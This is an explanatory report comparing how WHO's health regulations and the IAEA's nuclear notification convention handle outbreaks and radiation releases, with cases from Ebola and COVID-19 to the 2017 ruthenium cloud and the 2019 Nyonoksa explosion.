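In September 2019 Ebola was spreading in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and WHO had already declared an emergency over it. On 10 September WHO heard from unofficial sources that a patient with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. Further unofficial reports described a positive test and said the patient's contacts were in quarantine.

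When WHO asked about possible Ebola cases, Tanzania's government replied on 14 September that there were none, but it declined to send samples to an outside laboratory for a second test. On 21 September WHO published a notice setting out what it had heard and when. The notice said the risk was difficult to assess because Tanzania had not supplied clinical data, the results of its investigation or details of other tests. Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to explain, and no case was ever confirmed.

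In the Tanzania case, WHO followed the procedure in Articles 9 and 10. It received an unofficial report, asked Tanzania to verify it, and disclosed the information when the answer was inadequate. The confidentiality rule in Article 11 did not prevent disclosure, because it protects notifications and consultations, and Tanzania's denial was neither. WHO could have used the same power sooner. Its public notice came eleven days after the first unofficial report, which is about half the longest incubation period of Ebola.

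WHO could tell the world that Tanzania was withholding information, but it had no legal means of getting the samples, so it could not find out whether the patient had died of Ebola.

### COVID-19, December 2019 to January 2020

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement on the Wuhan health authorities' website about cases of "viral pneumonia" of unknown cause. WHO's monitoring system picked up a ProMED report about the cases the same day. China's government had not yet notified WHO. ProMED had also carried the first news of SARS in 2003, a day before WHO reported it, according to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*.

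The next month went as follows:

- On 1 January WHO asked China for verification under Article 10.
- On 3 January China replied with information on 44 cases, after the 24-hour limit had passed.
- On 5 January WHO informed governments through its restricted website and published its first notice for the public.
- On 11 January a Chinese laboratory published the genome of the virus, which other countries needed to develop tests.
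- On 13 January Thailand reported the first case outside China.
- On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was passing between people.
- On 22 and 23 January the Emergency Committee met and could not agree. The Director-General did not declare an emergency.
- On 30 January the committee met again, and he declared one. By then 18 other countries had reported cases.

The first part of this worked fairly well. WHO took one day to ask and published a notice four days later, acting on a report that no government had sent it. Twenty years earlier, it would have had no legal right to press for an answer.

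The second part went worse. In recordings obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained in early January 2020 that China was not giving them enough data, while WHO praised China in public. Article 10 already allowed WHO to share what it knew with other governments if a country would not cooperate, but WHO did not publicly treat China as uncooperative, probably because it feared losing what access it had. The Director-General could also have declared an emergency on 23 January without the committee's agreement, as he did over mpox in 2022.

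The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one. The panel was at least as critical of governments, most of which did little in February despite the declaration. Eight more days of warning probably would not have changed much by themselves, although a delay of that length matters when cases double every few days.

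The Panel also proposed letting WHO publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without a government's prior approval. Governments did not include this power in the 2024 amendments.

### Suspected Marburg virus in Tanzania, 2025

Marburg virus causes a disease much like Ebola. On 10 January 2025 WHO received what it called reliable reports from sources inside Tanzania about suspected cases in Kagera, a region that borders Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda. WHO informed governments through the restricted website on 13 January, and on 14 January it published a notice listing nine suspected cases and eight deaths.

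Tanzania's health minister then announced that the tests had been negative. On 20 January the president, standing beside WHO's Director-General, said that a laboratory had confirmed a case in Kagera. By the time the outbreak ended in March, Tanzania had recorded two confirmed and eight probable cases, and all ten patients had died.

WHO relied on Article 9 again, and this time it went public after four days instead of eleven. It did not declare an emergency and had no good reason to, since no case had appeared abroad. At most, it might have used its power to publish even sooner, but four days seems a reasonable time for checking reports of a disease this alarming.

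Publicity may have helped bring about the confirmation. A government that has to deny an outbreak to journalists every day has a reason to settle the question, and the Director-General's visit gave it a dignified way to do so. But the positive result may simply have arrived that week, and two incidents in one country are too few to show that publicity works.

### Ebola again, in 2026

In the current Ebola epidemic, by contrast, WHO declared an emergency almost at once, yet the outbreak still became enormous. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, confirmed the virus on 15 May, and the Director-General declared an emergency two days later,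 on 17 May. In the 2018 to 2020 epidemic in the same part of the country, the declaration came 350 days after confirmation.

Think Global Health notes that some critics say WHO shared the alert too slowly because it waited for the laboratory result before making a public announcement. The Regulations do not require laboratory confirmation before WHO warns other governments. But if the alert came from the Congolese government, WHO could share it only if that government agreed or one of the four conditions in Article 11 was met.

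The months before the ten days in May matter more than the ten days themselves. Genetic sequencing suggests the outbreak began in February, according to AP's *WHO says Congo’s Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026), and doctors mistook some early cases for malaria and typhoid. The country's most widely available Ebola tests do not reliably detect this species of the virus. Samples had to travel to Kinshasa, across a country where fighting had displaced many people.

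Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) chart unofficial reports of illness resembling viral haemorrhagic fever that BEACON, an outbreak monitoring network, collected in those months before the declaration. Fevers are common in Ituri and most have other causes, so it was harder to tell at the time which reports mattered than it is now. WHO's right to use unofficial sources has limited value if nobody nearby can test the patients.

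When health officials announced the outbreak, they already knew of 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when the West African epidemic was announced in 2014. Only the West African epidemic was larger overall. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. A week later the totals had passed 12,000 and 5,900, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

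### Does WHO defer too much to governments?

The most common criticism of WHO is that it waits for governments even when it does not have to. Its routine procedures partly support this criticism. PAHO's *Event Surveillance* says staff do not consider a risk assessment complete until the member state has verified the event. Kluberg and colleagues observe that WHO generally needs the consent of national authorities to confirm an outbreak publicly, which may partly explain why confirmation took a median of 49 days. The Regulations require neither practice, since they oblige WHO to ask for verification but not to obtain it.

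WHO's defenders reply that it has no laboratories or hospitals in the affected country. Almost everything it learns after the first rumour comes through the government, and a government that feels humiliated may stop sharing information. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, argue from the experience of WHO's Western Pacific office that the communication system works there. They credit the trust built by regular exercises and contact between emergencies. Li and Li both worked for that office, so they were judging their own system. The COVID-19 outbreak began in their region a few months after the article appeared.

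Tanzania's conduct in 2019 partly supports the defenders of diplomacy, because it shared no samples even after WHO complained publicly. But four months later, WHO's more diplomatic approach to China did not produce prompt data either. If tact does not reliably bring in information, WHO loses fairly little by publishing what it has. It would lose more with a country that is cooperating slowly but honestly, and from Geneva it can be hard to tell such a country from one that is stalling.

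### The people who report without permission

Some of WHO's unofficial sources may take a considerable risk by speaking. Sara Davies, a political scientist who studies disease surveillance, has argued that the Regulations depend on such people but do not protect them from their own governments. WHO may keep a source's name confidential, but a ministry can often guess who had access to a test result.

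In September 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist at a hospital in Jeddah, reported through ProMED that he had found a new coronavirus in a patient. This was the first public news of MERS, a disease that kills about a third of known patients. Zaki lost his job and went back to Egypt. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat group about what looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and the authorities later withdrew the reprimand.

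These cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how common such cases are. But they are consistent with the fear of punishment that many field epidemiologists reported in the Asia-Pacific survey.

WHO can say that it protects its sources where it can. It did not name its Tanzanian sources in 2025, for example, and services such as ProMED let people pass on information without being publicly named. Effective protection would need national laws against punishing people who report, which the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations do not require. Governments were unlikely to agree to such a requirement, because it would oblige them to protect people who bypass official channels.

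### Penalties for governments that report

South Africa's scientists quickly identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021. The next day, the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron and advised against such bans. By 28 November, 56 countries had introduced travel measures because of the variant. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting variants.

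The travel bans targeted southern Africa, but Omicron was already in Europe when South Africa reported it. Dutch scientists soon found the variant in samples they had collected before the report. The United Kingdom lifted its restrictions on the region after about three weeks because Omicron was spreading within the UK.

In 2014, too, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states went beyond its recommendations and imposed travel bans or other measures against the countries with Ebola outbreaks. Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist, has studied why governments impose such barriers and how the prospect of them affects reporting. She attributes the barriers in large part to domestic politics. Closing a border is a quick, visible way for a government to show voters that it is acting, and the harm falls on a foreign country whose people can't vote against that government.

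It is harder to establish whether fear of these penalties makes governments report later, because nobody can observe the reports that governments decide not to send. The fall in African meningitis reporting after Saudi Arabia's vaccination rule is some evidence that it does. South Africa's reporting of Omicron suggests that a country with a well-run health system may report anyway. However, South Africa had a lot of scientific prestige at stake, and its laboratories shared data openly, so hiding the variant would have been difficult.

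New Zealand and several Pacific islands kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing their borders, so it is hard to persuade a health minister that closures never work. But banning travel only from the country that reported a variant does little against a virus that is already elsewhere, and it gives other governments a reason to let someone else report first.

Rewards could balance the penalties, but they have been less dependable. Donors quickly promised money after the 2026 Ebola declaration, but Think Global Health reports a complaint by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention that the pledges shrank from $500 million to $290 million within a week.

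### One alarm for very different emergencies

WHO has declared nine emergencies since the Regulations took effect. It declared none in 2025 and one in 2026.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
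| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, second declaration | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | Still in force |

The second mpox emergency lasted just over a year, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. Polio has been an emergency for more than twelve years.

Critics say that a yes-or-no decision on declaring an emergency cannot suit outbreaks as different as H1N1 influenza and Ebola. WHO declared the H1N1 emergency when only three countries had cases, and some critics accused it of spreading fear. It was too slow to declare one for Ebola in the eastern Congo. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. In April it said that a declaration would bring no added benefit, which is not one of the criteria in the Regulations.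 More than 1,400 people had died by the June meeting. The Director-General declared the emergency in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a city with an international airport.

There is only one alarm, so everyone involved has a reason to save it for the worst cases. By the time an event clearly qualifies, the best time to contain it may have passed. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the related criticism that a declaration is a sign of failure rather than a starting point.

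A lower alert level would have been more useful for early warning than the pandemic level that governments added in 2024. WHO already has a milder tool, since it can publish graded risk assessments at any time. In May 2026, for example, it rated the risk from Ebola as high within the region and low globally. Such a rating is more informative than a declaration alone, but publishing one does not lift the restriction on sharing a government's confidential reports.

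## Whom does the nuclear notification convention inform, and how does the public find out?

When a government reports a nuclear accident under the Early Notification Convention, the IAEA must tell other governments and the relevant international organisations. The convention does not require anyone to tell the public. The public usually finds out within hours anyway, mostly because the country has to warn people who live near the plant, and partly because the IAEA chooses to publish what it can.

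### How Chernobyl became known abroad

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries or its own public. On Monday morning, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the Swedish coast about 1,100 km from Chernobyl. Managers suspected a leak at Forsmark and evacuated most of the staff. Then other stations in Sweden and neighbouring countries also reported high readings. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union.

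Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials replied that they knew of none. At nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a Soviet television newsreader read a statement of a few sentences. It said that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor and that the government had set up a commission, but it did not mention when the accident had happened or that radiation had left the country.

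The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, but they were not binding. In early May 1986 the leaders of the G7 called for a binding convention. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an early warning system in a television address on 14 May. Government experts drafted the text of the convention in about four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three states agreed to be bound that day, which was enough to bring it into force on 27 October. The conference also adopted a companion treaty on emergency assistance among IAEA members.

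Five months is extraordinarily fast for a treaty. The speed probably also explains why the drafters left some of the most important terms undefined.

### Which accidents count

Under Article 1, a country must report an accident that meets three conditions:

1. It involves one of six kinds of facility or activity that the country, or a company or person under its control, is responsible for.
2. It releases radioactive material or is likely to.
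3. The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state.

The six kinds cover nearly all uses of nuclear material outside weapons. They are reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources for medicine, industry, farming and research, and radioactive power supplies in spacecraft. Reactors are covered "wherever located", with no exception for military ones, so a nuclear submarine's reactor is included. So would be the reactor of a satellite such as Kosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Other nuclear treaties are narrower. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, covers only civilian power plants on land, according to NRC's *Treaties and Conventions*, a guide by the American nuclear regulator.

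The convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Today, it would not oblige the United States to report an accident like the one in 1966, when an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside. Under Article 3, which does not mention weapons, countries only "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China all declared that they would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan went further in 2007 and agreed to tell each other immediately of any weapons accident that might cause fallout, though the convention would not oblige either of them to tell anyone else.

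### Who decides whether an accident is significant

The convention does not define "radiological safety significance" and sets no threshold for dose, quantity of radioactive material or distance from the border. The country where the accident happened must give the notification, so in practice it applies the test first, and no international body can overrule it in time to matter.

The other words in Article 1 favour reporting. The article covers a release that is only "likely", that "may" cross a border and that "could" be significant abroad. A government that waits for measurements from across the border has therefore probably waited too long.

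A government still has room to argue about whether it must notify other countries. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, more than 300 km from Canada, partly melted, and for several days engineers feared that a hydrogen bubble inside it might explode. Under the wording adopted seven years later, a cautious government would have notified Canada during those days because nobody could rule out a large release, but a reluctant one could have argued that such a release was not likely. The small amount that escaped would have seemed to prove the reluctant government right.

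The word "significance" also excludes a lot of radiation that other countries can detect. Modern instruments pick up traces thousands of times too small to harm anyone, as they did with the ruthenium-106 that drifted over Europe in 2017. A country can therefore admit that its neighbours have measured radiation and still deny that it had to report anything.

Under a Euratom decision of 1987, a European Union member state must notify the European Commission and its neighbours when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own population from a radiological emergency. This trigger is much easier for outsiders to check than a government's judgement of an accident's significance, because they can find out whether people have been told to stay indoors. But it may come later, because a government can see an accident developing before it gives such an order.

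If two parties disagree about whether one of them should have reported an accident, Article 11 of the convention requires them to negotiate. If they haven't settled the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Parties can opt out of this second step, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A court might eventually decide who was to blame, but its ruling would come too late to warn anyone about the accident.

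### What a country must report, and how fast

The country must notify "forthwith", meaning without delay, but the convention sets no limit in hours. A health ministry, by comparison, has 24 hours after assessing an outbreak. "Forthwith" is stricter for a government acting in good faith, but a government acting in bad faith can evade it more easily because nobody can identify the moment when it missed the deadline.

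In its first message, the country must report the accident, its type, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The country sends this message to the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, to the states that the accident affects or may affect.

Article 5 then requires a fuller account, which the country must send "promptly". This includes:

- the facility or activity involved;
- the cause, as far as anyone knows it, and how the accident may develop;
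- the amount and type of radioactive material released, and the height it reached;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- how the release will probably behave over time.

The country has to send only the information it has at the time, and must add to it as it learns more. This makes sense because operators of a damaged reactor may not know for days how much radioactive material has escaped. But it also allows a government that has poor instruments, or chooses not to investigate, to comply while reporting very little.

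An affected country can ask for more information, and Article 6 requires the accident country to answer promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". But this duty applies to a country that is already providing information. The convention has no procedure for questioning a country that has said nothing.

### What the IAEA must pass on, and to whom

The country where the accident happened decides which neighbours it considers affected, but it cannot limit the news to them. Article 4 requires the IAEA to forward the first notification "forthwith" to every party to the convention, every IAEA member, any other state that the radiation may reach, and the relevant international organisations. The IAEA does not have to judge the accident serious first, and it does not need that country's consent.

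The IAEA must promptly provide the fuller account to any party, IAEA member or relevant international organisation that requests it, but newspapers, hospitals and city councils have no right to receive it.

The convention lists in some detail who must receive information, but the word "public" appears nowhere in it. Its preamble refers to providing information "as early as possible" to reduce the harm across borders, which governments can hardly do without warning the people who should stay indoors, but a preamble creates no duties. The drafters evidently expected each government to inform its own population.

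Other rules partly cover informing the public. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires a country to give appropriate emergency information to its own population and to the authorities of nearby states. European Union law requires member states to inform people affected by a radiological emergency without delay. Neither requires the IAEA to warn the public.

### Information given in confidence

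Under the last sentence of Article 5, recipients may use the information "without restriction", except when the notifying country has provided it in confidence. They may therefore publish what they receive unless that country's government asks them to keep it secret.

The exception applies to the fuller account under Article 5 but does not mention the short first notification, so a country has no express right to make the bare fact of an accident confidential. At the least, the country can't stop the IAEA from telling other governments, because Article 4 has no exception.

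The convention is less clear about details that a country marks as confidential. Article 4 obliges the IAEA to give the fuller account to any government that requests it, with no exception for confidential parts. Article 5 restricts how recipients use confidential information. The two articles fit together best if the IAEA can pass confidential details to governments but neither it nor they may publish them. A country with something to hide could argue that "in confidence" means for the IAEA only, and the text does not quite rule that out.

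On the first reading, the nuclear rules require more openness between governments than the health rules do. WHO may have to withhold a confidential outbreak report from other countries, but the IAEA must forward a nuclear notification at once.

### Who is bound

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, of which 132 are states and four are organisations (Euratom, WHO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization). The convention took effect for the latest state, Kyrgyzstan, on 17 October 2025.

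Every country that operates a nuclear power plant is a party to the convention, so the gaps matter less than in most treaties of this size. The most worrying absence is probably North Korea, which has a reactor at Yongbyon and left the IAEA in 1994. Under Article 8, a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear country outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to study whether it should have its own radiation monitoring system. Monitoring is a decent substitute for notification, but it gives no warning before the radiation arrives.

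### The Incident and Emergency Centre and USIE

The IAEA receives notifications at its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which it set up in 2005 and staffs at all hours. According to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, the centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. It goes into full operation when a report meets set criteria, such as a declared emergency at a power plant.

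Governments send their reports through USIE, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. Submitting a standard form alerts the centre, and USIE alerts other users once the report is on the site. Countries can also use it to request help or to report security incidents such as the theft of nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *USIE*, the site admits only officials designated by governments and international organisations, requires two-factor authentication and encrypts what it stores.

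The IAEA also restricts access to the part of its operations manual that lists emergency contacts, to keep those lines free for emergencies.

In about 2021 USIE had more than 1,400 users from over 150 member states and 19 organisations. More recently the centre's director, Carlos Torres Vidal, said the IAEA's emergency platforms had over 1,500 users from 173 member states and 21 organisations (Energy Jobline, 2026). Far fewer countries have joined the convention. Any country with access may warn its own population once a report is on USIE, and the accident country can object only to the use of details it gave in confidence.

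Each country needs a way to get a report from the plant to the IAEA in Vienna. In the United States, the plant's operator reports to the regulator, which reports through the State Department, the national contact point. In another country, this extra step could let the foreign ministry delay a report for diplomatic reasons.

### NEWS and the INES scale

The IAEA also runs a website for the public, the Nuclear Events Web-based System (NEWS). Each entry describes an event in a few paragraphs and usually gives the event's rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES).

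INES, which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. Raters assess harm to people and the environment, the loss of barriers and controls inside the facility, and the failure of safety systems meant to prevent accidents. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. Because of the third criterion, a near miss can be rated even if no radiation escaped.

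The country where the event happened assigns the rating, through a national officer who often works for the nuclear regulator. The IAEA can advise but cannot impose a different one. Early ratings also rest on poor information, and Japan took a month to raise Fukushima to level 7. A country may well be tempted to start with a low rating, but having to raise it repeatedly probably damages the country's reputation more than an honest high rating would.

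Participating countries are asked to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, as well as lesser events that attract international interest, but reporting is voluntary. Unlike under the convention, an event does not have to threaten another country. Many entries on NEWS concern overexposed workers or stolen radioactive sources, events that would rarely require notification under the convention. The public can therefore read about a fairly minor accident at a factory, while a serious one may be missing for as long as the government prefers not to post it.

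INES is for explaining events to people, not for deciding how to respond to them. A rating of 5 does not trigger an evacuation or mean that other countries must check their food imports.

### The Director General's statements

The IAEA's quickest way to reach the public is to publish a statement. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, does this often. An October 2025 statement on the war in Ukraine was number 318 in its series, according to a list in Counter-IED Report.

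The IAEA's authority to make these statements comes from outside the convention. In an action plan endorsed after Fukushima, its members asked the agency's staff to give governments and the public timely, understandable information in an emergency, including an analysis of what might happen next. The plan is not binding, but it gives the IAEA its members' approval to speak publicly. The agency still depends heavily on the country where the accident happened for facts, and must respect any confidentiality that country requests.

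### An imagined accident

Suppose a nuclear power plant 50 km from a border loses its cooling. The first hour here follows American rules, which give an operator 15 minutes after declaring an emergency to alert state and local authorities, and no more than an hour to tell the regulator. Except for the 24 hours that INES allows for a rating, the later times are invented, because the convention requires notification "forthwith" without setting a deadline.

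| Time | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The operator declares a general emergency, the most serious class | Plant staff |
| 10:15 | The operator alerts local authorities, which sound the sirens | People nearby |
| 11:00 | The operator has told the regulator | The national government |
| 11:45 | The national contact point calls the country downwind and submits a form on USIE | The neighbour and the IAEA |
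| 12:15 | The IAEA confirms that the form is genuine and releases it to USIE users | Governments worldwide |
| 14:00 | The Director General publishes a statement | The public worldwide |
| 10:00 next day | The national officer posts a provisional rating of 5 on NEWS | The public, with a measure of severity |

People near the plant learn of the accident an hour and a half before the neighbouring government does. They can phone people elsewhere, so foreign journalists would probably have the story before the form reached the IAEA in Vienna. For an accident like this, USIE mainly gives governments reliable details about something they have already heard of.

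If the government suspects sabotage and tells the IAEA in confidence, the Director General can still announce the accident, its location and the wind direction, but should not mention the suspected sabotage. If the IAEA is allowed to share confidential details with governments, it should include the suspected cause when a neighbouring country asks for the full account.

The result changes much more if the reactor is at a closed military site with no town nearby. There are no sirens, and officials may persuade themselves that the release will not matter abroad. If so, they submit no form, the IAEA has nothing to forward, and no rating appears on NEWS. The first public sign may be a detector reading in another country, as it was at Forsmark.

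### What WHO can do that the IAEA cannot

Unlike WHO, the IAEA has no express right to use unofficial sources. The convention does not forbid it to read the news or look at foreign radiation measurements, and its staff do ask governments about worrying reports, but the convention does not oblige a government that has reported nothing to answer them within 24 hours or at all. The Director General also cannot declare an international nuclear emergency. The operator or the national authorities declare the emergency at the plant, and the country itself assigns the INES rating. WHO might fill part of the gap, because the International Health Regulations also cover radiation. It could ask a government about a suspected release and, if the danger to health were great enough, declare a public health emergency. It has never declared one for a nuclear accident, and would presumably leave the lead to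 the IAEA, which has the nuclear experts.

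## What happens when a nuclear release goes unreported or is denied?

If a government hides a large release of radioactive material, other countries can often detect it by filtering the air and measuring what they catch, but neither they nor the IAEA can make that government explain what happened. In 2017 scientists traced a radioactive cloud over Europe to one region of Russia, and no country has admitted releasing it. In 2019 Russia acknowledged a deadly explosion at a weapons test site, while several of its monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad. AI incidents have no real equivalent to this kind of air monitoring.

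### Ruthenium over Europe in 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106 in the air to the Ring of Five, an informal network through which scientists in 22 countries exchange measurements. Ruthenium-106 is a radioactive metal that forms when uranium splits in a reactor, and half of it decays in about a year. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway also reported it later that day. Some national authorities informed the public two days later.

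*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,100 measurements of ruthenium in the air and about 200 of ruthenium deposited on the ground. The highest reading in Europe, at Zimnicea in southern Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or 0.176 radioactive decays per second in each cubic metre of air. That was harmless, but at least 17,000 times the smallest amount the monitoring laboratories can typically detect.

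People near the source may have been less safe. Masson and colleagues estimated the total release at about 250 trillion becquerels. IRSN (2017), France's radiation protection institute, calculated that an accident of this size in France would have required protecting people within a few kilometres, and that food would have exceeded legal limits for radioactivity up to a few tens of kilometres away.

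### How scientists traced the probable source

Masson and colleagues began by ruling out other explanations:

- A reactor accident would have released many radioactive substances, but the filters contained almost nothing unusual except ruthenium.
- Doctors treat eye tumours with ruthenium sources of less than 10 million becquerels each. Someone would have had to melt more than 25 million of them.
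- A satellite burning up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude. On the Sonnblick, an Austrian mountain, the concentration was about a thirtieth of that in Klagenfurt, the nearest low-lying station. Space organisations also reported no missing satellite.

That left a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel. To locate it, the researchers relied heavily on data from Romania, where dozens of stations measure several times a day. Most European stations change their filters weekly. Ruthenium reached eastern Romania on 29 September, moved west and was gone by 4 October. The cloud was about as wide as the country, so it had probably travelled a long way. The researchers then used a weather model to trace the air at Zimnicea, in southern Romania, backwards from every third hour of 30 September. Two of the paths passed very close to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses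 fuel, on 25 or 26 September.

IRSN had already used the measurements to estimate where the release came from. It simulated a release from each point on a map and counted how many of the real measurements each simulation matched to within a factor of two. The best matches came from simulated releases between the Volga and the Urals.

The ruthenium could also be used to date the fuel. Some filters held traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its radioactivity in 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore halves about every 44 days. The measured ratio, about 0.00027, meant that the fuel had left its reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. Reprocessing plants usually wait at least four years, because fresher fuel is much more dangerous to handle.

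Mayak had a reason to hurry because it had agreed to make a powerful cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy, and cerium-144 loses half its radioactivity in 285 days. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), Mayak could not meet the specifications, and the organisers cancelled the experiment in February 2018.

The evidence that Mayak was the source is strong but circumstantial. A French organisation took eight soil samples around Mayak, but access restrictions kept it at least 16 km away, and only one sample contained an abnormal amount of ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) later found that the ruthenium was consistent with civilian nuclear activity. This fits Mayak's work for the experiment but does not identify the plant as the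 source.

### What Russia and the IAEA did about it

On 9 October 2017 the authorities of two regions in the Urals ruled out a release there. On 21 November Russia's weather service said it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, but Mayak immediately denied being the source. In December officials suggested that the ruthenium had come from a satellite.

A Russian Academy of Sciences institute then set up a commission with foreign experts, which met twice in 2018. One of its French members told Physics Today that all the foreign members thought the source was probably in the Mayak region, and that the Russian members disagreed. Leonid Bolshov, who chaired the commission, accepted the measurements but not the conclusion, citing low soil contamination. European nuclear regulators asked to take measurements on site but got no positive answer, according to *2017*, a statement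 by their joint group, ENSREG.

The IAEA asked 43 European member states on 7 October for their measurements and any known sources. All sent data, and none reported an accident. The IAEA compiled the readings in *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2017), which carries the words "free for public use". But ENSREG notes that the IAEA made the document available only to registered USIE users. Hungary's nuclear regulator put a copy on its own site.

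The IAEA did not name a source. It had no right to inspect Mayak for this purpose, and the convention gives it the role of passing on what governments report, not investigating them. It could still have published its own assessment of the cloud's origin, as IRSN did, but presumably it did not want to contradict a member state on the basis of weather models. The event also received no INES rating, because the country concerned has to report an event first. The French member of the commission thought it probably deserved a 4 or 5.

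Even if Mayak was responsible, Russia might not have broken the convention, since the levels abroad were harmless.

A denial can also be honest. In June 2020 Nordic stations found traces of several reactor products, with about 100,000 times less ruthenium than at Zimnicea. IAEA (2020) reported that none of the governments that replied knew of an event that could explain the traces. By early July, 37 European countries, including Russia, had said this, according to World Nuclear News' *Source of low-level European release remains unknown*. The IAEA thought the source was probably a reactor in operation or under maintenance. A release this small might have come from work that the operator considered routine.

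### The explosion at Nyonoksa in 2019

On 8 August 2019 a device exploded at a missile test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. The Defence Ministry said that a rocket engine had blown up and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported on its website that radiation had briefly risen, then deleted the notice. Two days after the explosion, the state nuclear company Rosatom acknowledged that five of its employees had died and that the test had involved "isotopic power sources" (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). On 21 August the Kremlin's spokesman appeared to confirm that the weapon was a nuclear-propelled missile.

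Doctors who treated the injured told The Moscow Times (2019) that nobody had warned them their patients were victims of a nuclear accident. One local doctor was later found to have caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, in his body.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions, detected the blast at four of its stations. The CTBTO also has stations that identify radioactive particles, including seven in Russia run by the Defence Ministry. These could have helped show what had exploded. But by 13 August only two of the seven were sending data, according to Webb, and two more had resumed by 20 August. Russia blamed "communication and network issues".

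Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) examined how likely it was that the stations had failed independently at the same time. As a rough illustration, if each station is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least five of the seven are down on a given day is about 1 in 170,000. A fault in a shared network would make this far more likely, so the calculation does not prove that anyone switched them off. But Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that two stations in European Russia went silent before two in Siberia. That order looks more like a response to a drifting cloud than the result of a single broken cable.

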